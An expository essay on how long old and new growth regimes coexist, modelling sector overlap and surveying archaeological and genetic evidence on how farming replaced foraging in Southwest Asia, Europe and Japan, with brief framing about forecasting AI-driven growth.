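# How long old and new growth regimes coexist during economic transitions

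## What it means for two growth regimes to coexist, and how the overlap is measured

A growth regime is a way of producing that sets the economy's typical growth rate while it dominates. Accounts of human history usually distinguish three regimes. Everyone lived by foraging (hunting, fishing and gathering wild food) until some people took up farming about 10,000 years ago. Industry became the main source of growth only in the last two or three centuries.

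The regimes differ greatly in speed, which is usually measured by doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate g, the doubling time is 0.693/g, so an economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years and obtained doubling times of roughly 230,000 years for foraging, 860 years for farming and 15 years for industry. The two older figures rest on guesses about ancient population because there are no records of Stone Age output. The industrial figure is easier to check. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman (2020) in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

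Some writers doubt that the past falls into separate regimes. *Phase transitions and AGI*, a forum post on the same data, favors the economist Michael Kremer's explanation, in which a larger population has more ideas, the ideas support a still larger population, and growth speeds up along a single curve. When Roodman plots world output on logarithmic scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as gentle bumps on a nearly straight line. A problem with such curves is that they reach infinity at a finite date, which is 13 November 2026 for one that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted to world population in 1960. But this disagreement is about how world totals grew. On either view, foragers and farmers shared the world for thousands of years, and archaeologists can try to date how long they did so in any one place.

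The overlap is the period in which the old and new regimes both produce a substantial part of output or support a substantial part of the population. Its length matters to people who forecast the effects of AI, because a long overlap would leave human workers with a large part in production for decades and give governments time to notice the change and respond. *A note on historical economic growth*, an essay on such forecasts, argues that a further acceleration is plausible whether past growth was one smooth curve or a series of regimes, though the case is a little weaker for a series. An exchange attached to the forum post *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* considers how much warning output figures would give if US output doubled in 15 years and then again in 7. Someone who watched only those figures would first suspect a new regime at the end of the 7-year doubling,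 when the point of no return might already have passed.

### Four dates

Any figure for an overlap depends on four dates.

- Onset is the date at which the new regime begins to take labour, land or output from the old one.
- The detection date is when the new regime first changes total growth enough for an observer to notice.
- Crossover is when the new regime becomes larger than the old one, by a stated measure.
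- The end is when the old regime stops being a substantial producer.

Onset can come long before crossover. Hanson's fit puts the crossover from foraging to farming at about 4700 BC, by which time populations that ate domesticated plants and animals had been growing for several millennia.

Whether people can detect a new growth regime depends on how long they can observe it, as well as on the economy itself. With a doubling time of 860 years, output grows by less than 6% in a 70-year life, too little to distinguish from the effects of good and bad harvests. Even in the long series that Hanson used, the main departures from the fitted curve are swings that last 500 to 1,500 years. Roodman remarks that people hardly foresaw either of the two great accelerations and named them only afterwards.

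The end is the hardest of the four to determine, because an old regime usually shrinks without disappearing completely. Some people still forage today, for example. A historian therefore has to choose a threshold, such as a tenth of output or a fifth of the land, and the choice can move the date by centuries.

### How the measure, the area and the end marker change the answer

*A sociometabolic reading of the Anthropocene* (Fischer-Kowalski, Krausmann and Pallua, 2014) reconstructs how much of the world's population lived by foraging, by farming and by industry from 10,000 BC to AD 2000. Farmers live more densely than foragers, so when measured by population, farming overtakes foraging while foragers still use most of the land.

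The overlap is much longer when measured by land. For *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use*, the ArchaeoGLOBE Project (2019) asked 255 archaeologists to grade land use in 146 regions at ten dates. The project called foraging "widespread" where people practised it on more than a fifth of a region's land. Foraging was widespread in 60% of regions 8,000 years ago, 37% 3,000 years ago and 27% in 1850. These percentages rest on expert judgement and give small and large regions equal weight, but they put the worldwide overlap by land at close to 10,000 years.

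The crossover date can differ just as much depending on whether it is measured by output or employment. Suppose a worker in the new sector produces four times as much as a worker in the old one. When the two sectors' outputs are equal, the old sector still employs four workers out of five, so crossover comes later by employment than by output. The date can also depend on the formula, even with a single measure. From one series of world output, Hanson dates industry's crossover to 1903 with one formula and to 2020 with another.

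The measured overlap depends on the area chosen. Suppose everybody in one valley switches from foraging to farming in a single year, and everybody in a second valley does the same a thousand years later. Neither valley has any overlap, but the two together have a thousand years of it. If overlap is measured from the first farmer to the last forager, the overlap in a larger area is always at least as long as in any place inside it.

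Perrin and Manen (2021), in *Potential interactions between Mesolithic hunter-gatherers and Neolithic farmers in the Western Mediterranean*, looked for pairs of reliably dated forager and farmer sites within about 80 kilometres and 100 years of each other, which is nearly the smallest scale the evidence allows. They found no such pairs in most of the western Mediterranean. In southern Italy, about 200 years separate the last known foragers from the first farmers. Perrin and Manen acknowledge that missing sites may explain part of that gap. Radiocarbon dating also seldom narrows an event to less than a century, so an overlap of a few decades could easily go undetected.

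Overlaps appear when the areas studied are larger. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, fitted a model of two competing populations to radiocarbon dates from three areas of about 50,000 square kilometres each. They estimated how long it took for farmers to outnumber foragers and for foragers to disappear, counting from a century before the earliest dated trace of farming. In eastern Iberia, farmers outnumbered foragers after about 175 years, and foragers disappeared after about 341. The figures are 417 and 523 years for the Japanese island of Kyushu, and 458 and 735 for Denmark.

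In Denmark, the estimated length of the transition depends heavily on how it is measured. It took about 450 years by crossover and more than 700 by the disappearance of the foragers. Even the longer figure may be too short, because some foragers remained at the end of the study period in over half of the simulations that fitted the Danish evidence. Farmers had reached the area just south of Denmark by about 5200 BC but advanced no further for over a thousand years. Counting from their arrival there to the disappearance of the foragers gives roughly 1,800 years.

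The longest European figures use the most generous end marker, the last group known to have lived by foraging. *2000 years of parallel societies in Stone Age Central Europe* (2013) reports on human remains from one site, the Blätterhöhle. Some of the people there ate as farmers did. Others, who carried the maternal DNA typical of older European foragers, lived on wild food and freshwater fish more than 2,000 years after farming reached the region. The remains are good evidence that foraging survived, but weak evidence that foragers were still a substantial part of the population, which an overlap in the sense used here requires. The northeast Baltic is an intermediate case. *Parallel worlds and mixed economies* describes foragers and farming groups who lived in the same region there for nearly a thousand years, with little sign that the foragers took up farming.

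For the spread of farming through Europe, the overlap can be zero, two centuries or two millennia, depending on the measure, area and markers used. Each figure may be correct for the choices behind it, but it is very hard to interpret unless those choices are stated.

### The simplest model: an old sector plus a new one

A simple model shows what determines the time between the dates. In the model, total output is the sum of the output of an old sector and a new one. The old sector grows 3% a year. The new one starts at 0.1% of the old one's size and grows at a faster rate, n.

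Total growth is the average of the two growth rates, with each sector weighted by its share of output. If s is the new sector's share, then

total growth = 3% + s × (n − 3%).

Suppose we detect the new sector when it adds one percentage point to the economy's growth, raising it from 3% to 4% a year. If the new sector doubles every year, its growth rate n is 100%, which is 97 points above the old sector's. To add one point of growth, it must then make up 1/97 of the economy, or 1.03%. The ratio of the new sector to the old is 1/96 at that share, 10.4 times what it was at the start.

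The ratio of new to old rises each year by a factor of 2/1.03, or 1.94. A 10.4-fold rise takes ln(10.4)/ln(1.94), or about 3.5 years. Crossover requires a 1,000-fold rise, from 0.001 to 1, which takes ln(1000)/ln(1.94), or about 10.4 years.

If the new sector grows 30% a year, it outpaces the old one by 27 percentage points. It must reach 1/27 of output, or 3.7%, before it adds a point to overall growth, and the ratio of new to old output rises by a factor of only 1.26 a year. Detection then comes after about 15.7 years and crossover after about 29.7. The table also shows a slower case and one measure of the overlap, the time the new sector takes to go from 10% to 90% of output.

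| New sector's growth per year | Its share of output at detection | Onset to detection | Onset to crossover | Detection to crossover | From 10% to 90% of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 3.5 years | 10.4 years | 6.9 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 3.7% | 15.7 years | 29.7 years | 14.0 years | 18.9 years |
| 10% | 14.3% | 77.8 years | 105.1 years | 27.3 years | 66.8 years |

The time from detection to crossover depends on the gap between the two growth rates, not on the new sector's starting size. If the new sector had started ten times smaller, detection and crossover would both come later by the same amount (3.5 years if it doubles yearly, 9.9 years if it grows 30% a year), so the interval between them would not change. The interval is longer when the new sector grows more slowly, but the sector is then already a large part of the economy when it is detected. At 10% growth,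 three-quarters of the time from onset to crossover has passed by then.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses "explosive growth" for a year in which world output exceeds its previous maximum by more than 30%. In the model's yearly-doubling case, the economy passes that growth rate after about nine years, before crossover. If the new sector grows only 30% a year, total growth is 16.5% at crossover and never exceeds 30%.

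By the same arithmetic, Hanson's doubling times for foraging and farming imply that farming would need about 5,500 years to rise from a tenth of world output to nine-tenths. Individual regions switched to farming in a few centuries because their farming populations grew far faster than the world average of less than 0.1% a year, partly through migration. Even in Kyushu, where farming populations grew more slowly than in Denmark or Iberia, the rate was about 2% a year.

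### What the sum leaves out

In the sum, neither sector affects the other. The old one keeps growing at 3% forever, and in the yearly-doubling case it is 36% larger at crossover than at the start. Foragers, however, lost land to farmers, so Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues let each population reduce the other and let some foragers become farmers. An old sector can also fund the new one. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, a forum post that models a fully automated economy, assumes that the existing economy pays for the first robots and factories. Total output doubles in about five years if the existing economy diverts 13% of its output to them, and in about twelve if it diverts only 0.1%. Hanson also tried a formula in which the regimes can help or displace one another.

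The sum also sets no limit on how large the new sector can grow. Hanson points out that fast-growing activities are common and almost always slow down as they come up against the size of the whole economy. Suppose the new sector doubles yearly for five years and then its growth drops to 3%. Total growth rises to about 4.4% in the fifth year and then falls back to 3%, and the new sector stays at 2.7% of output. Until the slowdown, the output figures are identical to those of a real change of regime, so an observer who detects the extra point of growth cannot yet know whether crossover will follow.

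Finally, the sum omits price changes. It adds quantities at fixed prices, but a sector that doubles its output every year will usually have to cut its prices. If the price halves each time the quantity doubles, the sector's revenue stays constant while the old sector's grows. Statisticians who weight each sector's growth by its share of current spending would then give the new sector a shrinking weight, and its contribution to total growth would start at about a tenth of a percentage point and decline. By that measure, the new sector would never reach detection or crossover, however much it produced.

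## From first cultivation to dependence on farming in Southwest Asia

Foragers in the Fertile Crescent, which curves from Jordan and Israel through Syria and southeastern Turkey to western Iran, developed farming themselves, whereas Europe and Japan received it from outside. No date marks the arrival of farmers in the Fertile Crescent because foraging and farming overlapped within individual villages, where people ate both wild and cultivated food.

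*Harvesting cereals at Tappeh Sang-e Chakhmaq and the introduction of farming* dates the whole change, from mobile foragers to settled farmers with herds, to about 13,000–7000 BC. The table breaks this change into steps and adds the first states. All dates are approximate.

| Step | Date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Settled foragers (the Natufian culture) | 13,000–9500 BC | Hamlets with remains of wild food |
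| Cultivation of wild cereals | From about 9700 BC | Large finds of wild cereals, with plump grains and field weeds |
| First domesticated cereals | 8700–8200 BC | Some ears that do not shatter |
| Herding of goats and sheep | By about 8000 BC | Bones showing that people killed young males and kept females |
| Villages living mainly from crops and herds | 7500–7000 BC | Mostly non-shattering ears, herd animals, large permanent villages |
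| First states | 3500–3100 BC | Cities, writing and records of taxes |

People in Southwest Asia settled thousands of years before they depended on crops. According to *Multi-isotope evidence of population aggregation in the Natufian and scant migration*, the Natufians of the Levant lived in hamlets for much or all of the year, but permanent villages of several hundred people appeared only after domestication had begun.

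The dates also differ within the region. Domesticated cereals appeared 400 to 1,000 years later in the eastern Fertile Crescent, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Prehistoric plant remains highlight diverse origins of cereal domestication*. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* finds that wild grasses remained a major food in the Zagros Mountains of Iran and Iraq after people in the Levant had turned to wild cereals. *Pathways to plant domestication in Southeast Anatolia* (Kabukcu, Asouti and colleagues, 2021) reports that people at Gusir Höyük in southeastern Turkey used wild legumes and nuts before they began to manage cereals around 8500 BC.

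### How fast cereals became domesticated

When a wild cereal ripens, its ear falls apart and scatters the seed. Rare mutants keep their seed on the stalk. They leave few offspring in the wild, but people who harvest ripe ears and resow the grain favour them without meaning to. Wild ears leave smooth scars where the segments separate, while domesticated ears leave rough ones because threshing tears the segments apart. Archaeologists count the scars on charred fragments, date the layer by radiocarbon and compare the share of rough scars at successive sites. A small share of rough scars is weak evidence of domestication, since about 10% of scars are rough even in modern wild barley.

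El-Hemmeh in southern Jordan has layers from before and after cereals were domesticated. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) reports that barley and emmer wheat there were still wild in 9400–8700 BC but domesticated by 7500–7000 BC. Across the Fertile Crescent, non-shattering ears became dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BC.

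Researchers once expected the change to take far less time. Hillman and Davies concluded in 1990, from experiments with wild einkorn wheat, that farmers could have domesticated it in 20 to 200 years. In *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?*, Tanno and Willcox (2006) tested this against 804 pieces of wheat ears from four sites in Turkey and Syria, as Bower (2006) reports in *Early farmers took time to tame wheat*. The oldest site had no domesticated wheat, one about 950 years younger had a little, and two later sites had progressively more. Shattering wheat was still common in fields some 2,000 years after the first non-shattering ears.

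Larger collections gave similar results. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014), in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*, estimated that the change to non-shattering cereals took 2,000 to 2,500 years or more. Allaby, Stevens and colleagues (2017), in *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication*, found that barley was almost entirely shattering before 9500 BC. The non-shattering share reached up to 30% at a few sites between 9000 and 8500 BC, and 100% at some sites after 7400 BC.

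Allaby and colleagues also estimated the advantage of non-shattering plants over shattering ones. For barley, it rose from under 0.2% per generation early in the ninth millennium BC to over 0.3% late in it. Cereals have one generation a year and mostly fertilise themselves, so the ratio of non-shattering to shattering plants grows by roughly that percentage annually. At 0.3%, the non-shattering share takes about 1,470 years to go from 10% to 90%. At 0.5%, it takes about 880 years, and barley in the northern Levant had an advantage above 0.5%. The same change would take a century with an advantage of 4.5%.

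Early cultivators may have kept the advantage small by topping up their stores with wild grain, leaving land fallow or changing how they harvested. Selection grew stronger around 8000 BC, when people began to use more sickles.

The series combines sites scattered over 3.5 million square kilometres because nobody has found one where people lived throughout the process. Many quick local changes at different dates could therefore look like a single slow one. Intermediate shares at individual sites count against that reading, but Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, dispute what those shares mean for wheat. Emmer has two versions of a gene that makes its ears shatter. If only one stops working, the top of the ear still shatters and the bottom does not, so a single plant leaves both kinds of scar. The proportion of each kind that reaches a village depends partly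 on when people harvest.

This is a serious objection to a timetable built on wheat scars, and it leaves room for a rival account in which people domesticated crops deliberately and quickly in one core area. It is weaker against the evidence from barley, the best documented of the three cereals, because one mutation can stop a whole barley ear from shattering. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* that scholars still disagree about how long domestication took, though opinion has moved towards a slow and unintended process.

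The start of cultivation is even harder to date. Archaeologists have often taken large grains as a sign of tilling and sowing. But Whitlam and colleagues found that barley at el-Hemmeh had nearly the same average grain size before and after domestication, and that larger grains tended to come from better-watered plants. The weeds mixed in with the early cereals were typical of ground not tilled every year. Early cultivation may have meant keeping grazing animals off a stand of wild cereals and resowing it now and then, which leaves few traces.

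Allaby and colleagues projected the early pace of selection backwards to estimate when it began. Their estimates were about 10,500 BC for barley in the northern Levant and about 20,000 BC in the south. These dates assume an initial frequency of one mutant in 100,000, and the selection might have come from gathering rather than planting. The start of cultivation could therefore shift by 10,000 years, depending on what counts as cultivation.

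### Low-level food production

The share of non-shattering ears measures how far a crop has changed, not how much of it people ate. A village with fully domesticated barley could still live mostly on game and nuts. Smith (2001), in *Low-Level Food Production*, gave that name to the wide middle ground between foraging and agriculture. Low-level food producers manage plants or animals, sometimes domesticated ones, but do not depend on domesticates for most of their food. Smith places the boundary zone with agriculture where domesticates supply about 30% to 50% of calories.

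The Nuaulu of the Indonesian island of Seram show how unclear that border is. They got 40% of their calories from wild food, 30% from domesticated crops and 30% from sago palms that they tended but had not clearly domesticated. Whether they count as farmers depends on how one classifies the palms.

In eastern North America, people domesticated at least four seed plants by about 3000 BC but did not depend on maize until about AD 1000. In Mexico, farming villages appeared about 5,500 years after domesticated squash. Smith's figure for the Near East, perhaps 3,000 years or more, looks high if the count begins with domesticated cereals, which appeared 700 to 1,700 years before villages that lived mainly from farming, by the dates in the table. Counting from the first cultivation of wild cereals gives 2,200 to 2,700 years. This is the better measure of the overlap because cultivated food counts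 as part of the new regime whether or not the plants were domesticated.

Smith argues that these mixed economies were stable solutions in their own right. According to *Mapping the Middle Ground between Foragers and Farmers*, the archaeologist Peter Bellwood takes the opposite view and compares adopting farming to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon. Some evidence supports Bellwood. In a sample of 200 recent societies, few relied on agriculture for between 5% and 45% of their living. But by the time of these societies, farmers had already taken much of the best land, so the sample is a poor guide to whether mixed economies could last before then.

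The 4,000 years in eastern North America amount to about 160 generations, too long to be a brief transition between two stable states. Winterhalder and Kennett list seven reasons, mostly social and economic, why mixed economies persisted. In Southwest Asia, farming eventually replaced the mixed economy, but people at the time had no reason to see their way of life as a transition.

### The gap before the first states

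In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott pointed to a longer delay. The first small states that collected taxes appeared in southern Mesopotamia around 3100 BC, more than 4,000 years after people in the wider region had settled down and domesticated crops. Scott concluded that farming alone does not lead to states. People who could fish, hunt, herd and plant had good reason to avoid relying on grain, which meant heavy work and, in crowded settlements, disease. Rulers favoured grain because it ripens above ground at a predictable time and officials can measure, store and transport it. In Scott's account, states formed where rulers could keep enough grain growers in one place, often by force.

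The long gap is well established, but it is not strong evidence for Scott's explanation. Cities also need dense populations and reliable surpluses, which may have taken a long time to build up. Farming was also still changing. *Between domestication and civilization* proposes that domesticating fruit trees and adding them to existing farmland contributed to the rise of cities in both Western Asia and China. If so, the farmers of 7000 BC still lacked some of what the first urban economies used.

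The gap also depends on the region. In Southwest Asia, villages lived mainly from farming for about 4,000 years before any state taxed them. Mesopotamia's first cities grew up some distance from where people had domesticated cereals, so part of the delay is the time farming took to spread and adapt to the river plains. In the lower Yangtze, the same area produced both domesticated rice and an early urban society, and the gap was roughly 1,000 years. Cereal domestication in China was largely complete by 4500–4000 BC, and the Liangzhu culture, which built a large walled city, arose around 3300 BC.

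### The Neolithic demographic transition

The Neolithic demographic transition was a rise in births that accompanied the move to farming, followed by a rise in deaths. Cereals supplied more energy, and mothers who had settled could have children closer together. Later, crowding, poor sanitation and a narrower diet killed more people, especially infants. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* summarises the archaeologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel's theory that populations grew by 1% to 2% a year until deaths caught up with births.

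The main evidence comes from cemeteries. Bocquet-Appel's index, explained in *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios*, is the number of people who died between ages 5 and 19 divided by the number who died at 5 or older. A higher index usually indicates more births. In a growing population, each generation is larger than the one before, so young people make up more of both the living and the dead. The index leaves out children under five because their skeletons are the ones most often missing from cemeteries.

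In Europe, the proportion of immature skeletons rose by 20% to 30% over 500 to 700 years, according to Bocquet-Appel's figures in Mongabay's *New evidence shows abrupt worldwide increase in birth rate during Neolithic period* (2006). The full transition took longer because it includes the later rise in deaths. In *When the world's population took off* (2011), Bocquet-Appel interprets the cemetery evidence as showing an increase of about two births per woman. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports a much larger increase for the Levant, from 4.5 births to 10.

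Such precise numbers deserve caution because, as *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* notes, skeletal samples are often small and people may have used a cemetery for centuries, which blurs the dates. The growth rates also cannot have lasted for the whole transition, since 1,000 people growing at 1% a year would become about 390,000 in 600 years. Growth that fast must have been confined to shorter periods or to places with plenty of empty land.

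### What one person could have noticed

In the 40 years since a villager's childhood, a village of 200 people would have grown to about 298 at 1% a year, about 442 at 2%, and only 207 at Hanson's average rate for the farming era. At 1% or 2%, anyone would have noticed the extra houses and children, but a run of good harvests or the arrival of another group could have had the same effect.

The causes of the growth were harder to see. If the average number of births per woman rose by two at a steady rate over 600 years, each generation of women had about a twelfth of a child more than their mothers. The crops changed just as slowly. In a field where half the barley was non-shattering, an advantage of 0.3% a year would have raised that share to 53% over the same 40 years.

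## Farmers and foragers side by side in Europe and Japan

In Japan and most of Europe, migrants brought farming to land where foragers already lived, so the overlap was largely between two populations rather than within single villages. How long the two coexisted depended on how fast the farmers multiplied, how fast the foragers declined and how many foragers became farmers.

### A model of two competing populations

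For their estimates of the overlap in eastern Iberia, Denmark and Kyushu, Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues adapted the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for species that compete or prey on each other. If H is the number of foragers and F the number of farmers, then each year

change in H = r × H × (1 − H/K) − d × H × F

change in F = R × F × (1 − F/L) + a × d × H × F − e × H × F

- r × H × (1 − H/K) is the foragers' own growth. A small population grows at the rate r, and growth stops at K, the largest number that can live by foraging.
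- d × H × F is the loss of foragers through contact with farmers. It includes deaths from violence or disease, the effects of losing hunting grounds, and people who left the region.
- R × F × (1 − F/L) is the farmers' growth towards their own limit, L. The rate R includes farmers who arrive from outside.
- a × d × H × F is adoption. Of the foragers lost through contact, a share a become farmers.
- e × H × F is the loss of farmers through contact with foragers.

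Suppose farmers have filled the land, so that F equals L, and only a few foragers remain. The foragers' growth rate is then r − d × L, and they die out if r is smaller than d × L. In trial runs with d set at 0.01, foragers coexisted with farmers indefinitely if r was above 1.5% a year and died out if it was lower. In the fits to the three real regions, the median estimate of r was below 1%.

Nobody knows how many people lived in these regions, so Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues used radiocarbon dates as a substitute, assuming that more people leave more remains. They labelled each date as forager or farmer, mostly following the original publications. They then drew values for the rates from plausible ranges, ran the equations by computer and generated artificial dates from the resulting populations. They kept the runs whose dates best matched the real ones.

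| Region | Radiocarbon dates | Years until farmers outnumbered foragers (95% interval) | Years until foragers disappeared (95% interval) | Accepted runs in which foragers disappeared by the end of the study period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 69 | 175 (137–213) | 341 (262–424) | 97.8% |
| Kyushu | 58 | 417 (315–513) | 523 (389–651) | 100% |
| Denmark | 102 | 458 (387–527) | 735 (669–795) | 44.6% |

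These estimates depend on several choices. To save computing time, Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues considered only cases in which farmers win in the long run, so the results are evidence of how long replacement took but not of whether it was inevitable. They also let at most 30% of the foragers lost through contact become farmers, which ruled out mass adoption of farming. The fitted runs begin with about one farmer for every seven foragers, so the estimates leave out any earlier period with only a few scattered farmers.

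Rice farmers from the Korean peninsula began to arrive in Kyushu around 1000 BC. According to the fitted model, the decline of the foragers seems to have driven the early stages of replacement more than rapid growth among the farmers did. Earlier work cited by Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues dates a visible rise in total population growth to around 715 BC, nearly three centuries after farming began. Poor soils for irrigated rice in the south of the island probably contributed to the delay.

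Ancient DNA suggests a faster transition in Denmark than the model does. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) reports an abrupt change around 3900 BC from people with forager ancestry to people descended mainly from Anatolian farmers. The diet changed just as abruptly, from mostly seafood to food from the land. But ancestry from the local foragers appears in some Danish farmers only from about 3450 BC, which suggests that a few forager groups survived for centuries before mixing with farmers.

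The two results are compatible if the surviving foragers were few and left few skeletons. Part of the difference may also come from how people are classified. Many old shell heaps on the Danish coast have settlement layers from the first centuries of farming on top of them, and classifying the people who fished there as foragers or farmers takes some judgement.

### The fishers of the Blätterhöhle

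The Blätterhöhle, where foraging lasted longest in Central Europe, is a burial cave in western Germany. *2000 years of parallel societies in Stone Age Central Europe* reports analyses of the bones and teeth of 29 people. Heavy nitrogen builds up at each step of a food chain, so people who eat a lot of freshwater fish have more of it in their bones than people who eat grazing animals. Sulphur helps show whether food came from rivers or land.

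The earliest people in the cave, from before 8300 BC, ate land animals. Of the people from the fourth millennium BC, 13 had the diet of farmers and nine lived largely on freshwater fish. All nine fishers carried maternal lineages typical of Europe's older foragers, compared with three of the 11 farmers whose lineage could be identified.

The fishers' radiocarbon dates run from about 3900 to 3450 BC, which is 1,600 to 2,050 years after farmers reached Central Europe around 5500 BC. The gap may be a little longer, because old carbon in freshwater fish makes the bones of people who eat them seem older than they are.

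The evidence that one community kept foraging throughout that time is much weaker. None of the human remains dates from between about 8340 and 3990 BC. Genetic simulations did not rule out that the fishers descended from the cave's earlier foragers, but the test is weak because a wide range of assumptions passed it.

Later genetic work also made the two groups harder to tell apart. The archaeologist Daan Raemaekers reports that one fisher had 72.6% forager ancestry, and so probably had some farmer ancestors. Three somewhat later people who ate a farmer's diet had between 39.5% and 51.9% forager ancestry. For about 400 years, people of similar ancestry but different diets buried their dead in the same cave.

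### Ancestry, peoples and ways of producing

Archaeologists can find three kinds of forager survival after farming arrives. Foragers' ancestry survives if they have descendants, however those descendants live. A foraging people survives if it remains a distinct community with its own customs. Foraging itself survives only if some people still get a substantial part of their food from it, and the overlap between growth regimes depends on this third kind of survival.

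Dragsholm Man, who died between about 4000 and 3700 BC and was buried in Denmark, had forager ancestry. But Allentoft and colleagues found that he ate a farmer's diet, and his grave goods were those of a farming culture. His burial is evidence that foragers' descendants survived the arrival of farming there, but it does not show that people kept foraging.

A single person could also move from one regime to the other. *Vittrup Man* (Fischer, Sjögren and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the life of a man whose body ended up in a Danish bog between about 3300 and 3100 BC. He had grown up further north, probably in Norway or Sweden, where he ate fish and sea mammals. In his late teens he joined a farming society and adopted its diet. Foraging societies therefore still existed within reach of Denmark some 700 years after farming arrived there.

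The wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse have the best evidence for comparing the different kinds of survival. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) analyses the genomes of 112 people who lived in and around this area between 8500 and 1700 BC. Farmers settled the fertile soils to the south around 5500 BC. The arrival of farming generally reduced forager ancestry to below 30% in the rest of western and central Europe, but in the wetlands it remained at about 50% until around 2500 BC, some 3,000 years longer than in most of Europe.

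Pure foraging did not last nearly as long as high forager ancestry. People in the wetlands had taken up farming by about 4200 BC, though they still got most of their food by hunting, fishing and gathering. More intensive farming, with a simple plough, began around 3000 BC. Measured by how people got their food, the overlap within the wetlands lasted about 1,200 years, less than half as long as the high forager ancestry. If the count starts with the farmers to the south, the overlap lasted about 2,500 years.

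In the wetland communities, all 43 men whose Y chromosomes Olalde and colleagues examined had paternal lineages found among earlier foragers, but 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. Most likely, women from farming communities joined the wetland groups and brought knowledge of farming with them. By contrast, the Blätterhöhle researchers note that farming women seldom marry into forager groups where foragers and farmers live side by side today.

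### Why the transition took centuries in some places and millennia in others

Across Europe, farming spread at about one kilometre a year. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) plotted the dates of 735 early farming sites against their distance from likely places of origin in the Near East. The slope of the line gave a speed of 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. At that pace, farming took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-west Europe.

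Migration alone can produce this speed. If farmers multiply at the edge of their territory and some of their children settle further out, the edge advances at

speed = √(g × m/T) / (1 + g × T/2)

where g is the yearly growth rate, T is the length of a generation, and m is the average squared distance that people move in a generation. The denominator reflects the years that children spend with their parents before they move. With growth of 3.2% a year, a 32-year generation and an m of 1,500 square kilometres, which corresponds to moves of about 39 km, the speed is 0.81 km a year.

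Each of Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues' three regions covers roughly 50,000 square kilometres, the area of a square about 220 km across. Farmers advancing 1 km a year would need some 220 years to cross that distance, even if each valley switched to farming as soon as they arrived. The competition model does not represent geography, so it cannot separate this crossing time from years in which foragers and farmers were neighbours. The crossing alone could account for most or all of the 175 years estimated for Iberia.

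Farming spread unevenly, however. Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition across different regions*, mapped local speeds from 918 sites and found that its spread slowed in northern Europe, in the Alps and west of the Black Sea. *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions* reports a similar slowdown towards the Atlantic coast. Three local conditions help explain the differences.

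**Soil and climate.** The first farmers of Central Europe preferred loess, a fertile, wind-deposited soil. Their methods did not suit the waterlogged land to the north, and crops from Southwest Asia may have grown poorly in cold, wet climates. A boundary between soils could therefore delay the spread of farming for centuries, even if farmers lived only a few days' walk away.

Foraging lasted longest where it yielded the most food. In Leiden University's *DNA study reveals remarkable stability in prehistoric Low Countries populations*, the archaeologist Harry Fokkens points out that the Rhine–Meuse delta offered game, fish, fruit and seeds in one place. Denmark's rich coasts also supported dense populations of foragers, and incoming farmers would have found it harder to displace them.

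Allentoft and colleagues say it remains a mystery why farmers paused for so long just south of Denmark. They suggest that the foragers may have been numerous and used to armed conflict. They also mention a theory that a change in climate around 4000 BC made farming easier further north, but other studies have not confirmed it. Imported axes suggest that the foragers traded with farmers throughout the delay, so they were not simply ignorant of farming.

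Foragers disappeared from Denmark long after farmers reached the frontier, but most of that time passed before many farmers lived in Denmark. Once they did, they replaced the foragers fairly quickly. In the Rhine–Meuse wetlands, by contrast, people combined farming and foraging for more than a thousand years.

### Replacement or adoption

Farming can spread because farmers move and multiply, or because foragers learn to farm. Fort inferred from the slow advance of farming in northern Europe that foragers there had adopted it, since in his models of migrating farmers it never spread more slowly than 0.68 km a year. The Danish genomes later showed that migrants had replaced most of the foragers, at least in Denmark.

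Slower population growth among the farmers could also explain the low speed. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* puts the speed in Scandinavia at 0.44 to 0.66 km a year and attributes it to this cause. In the formula above, halving the growth rate to 1.6% reduces the speed only from 0.81 to 0.69 km a year, and a rate of 1% reduces it to 0.59. Speed alone is therefore weak evidence of whether farming spread through migration or learning.

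In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) used the speed of farming's spread and ancient ancestry to estimate how often foragers became farmers. They simulated individuals who moved around a map of Europe, had children, died and sometimes learned to farm. They first set how far people moved so that farming advanced about 1 km a year, then varied the rate of learning until farmer ancestry declined with distance from Anatolia as it does in 618 ancient genomes. In the best match, about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year. This added only about 0.5% to the speed at which farming spread.

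The estimate stayed between about 0.07% and 0.13% a year when LaPolice and colleagues changed the map, the death rates or the age of the genomes. It is probably an upper limit for the adoption of farming through learning, because the simulations attributed all surviving forager ancestry to learning and none to intermarriage. It is also an average for the first expansion across a continent, and would describe the Rhine–Meuse wetlands poorly. The model cannot distinguish foragers who chose to farm from those whom farmers forced to.

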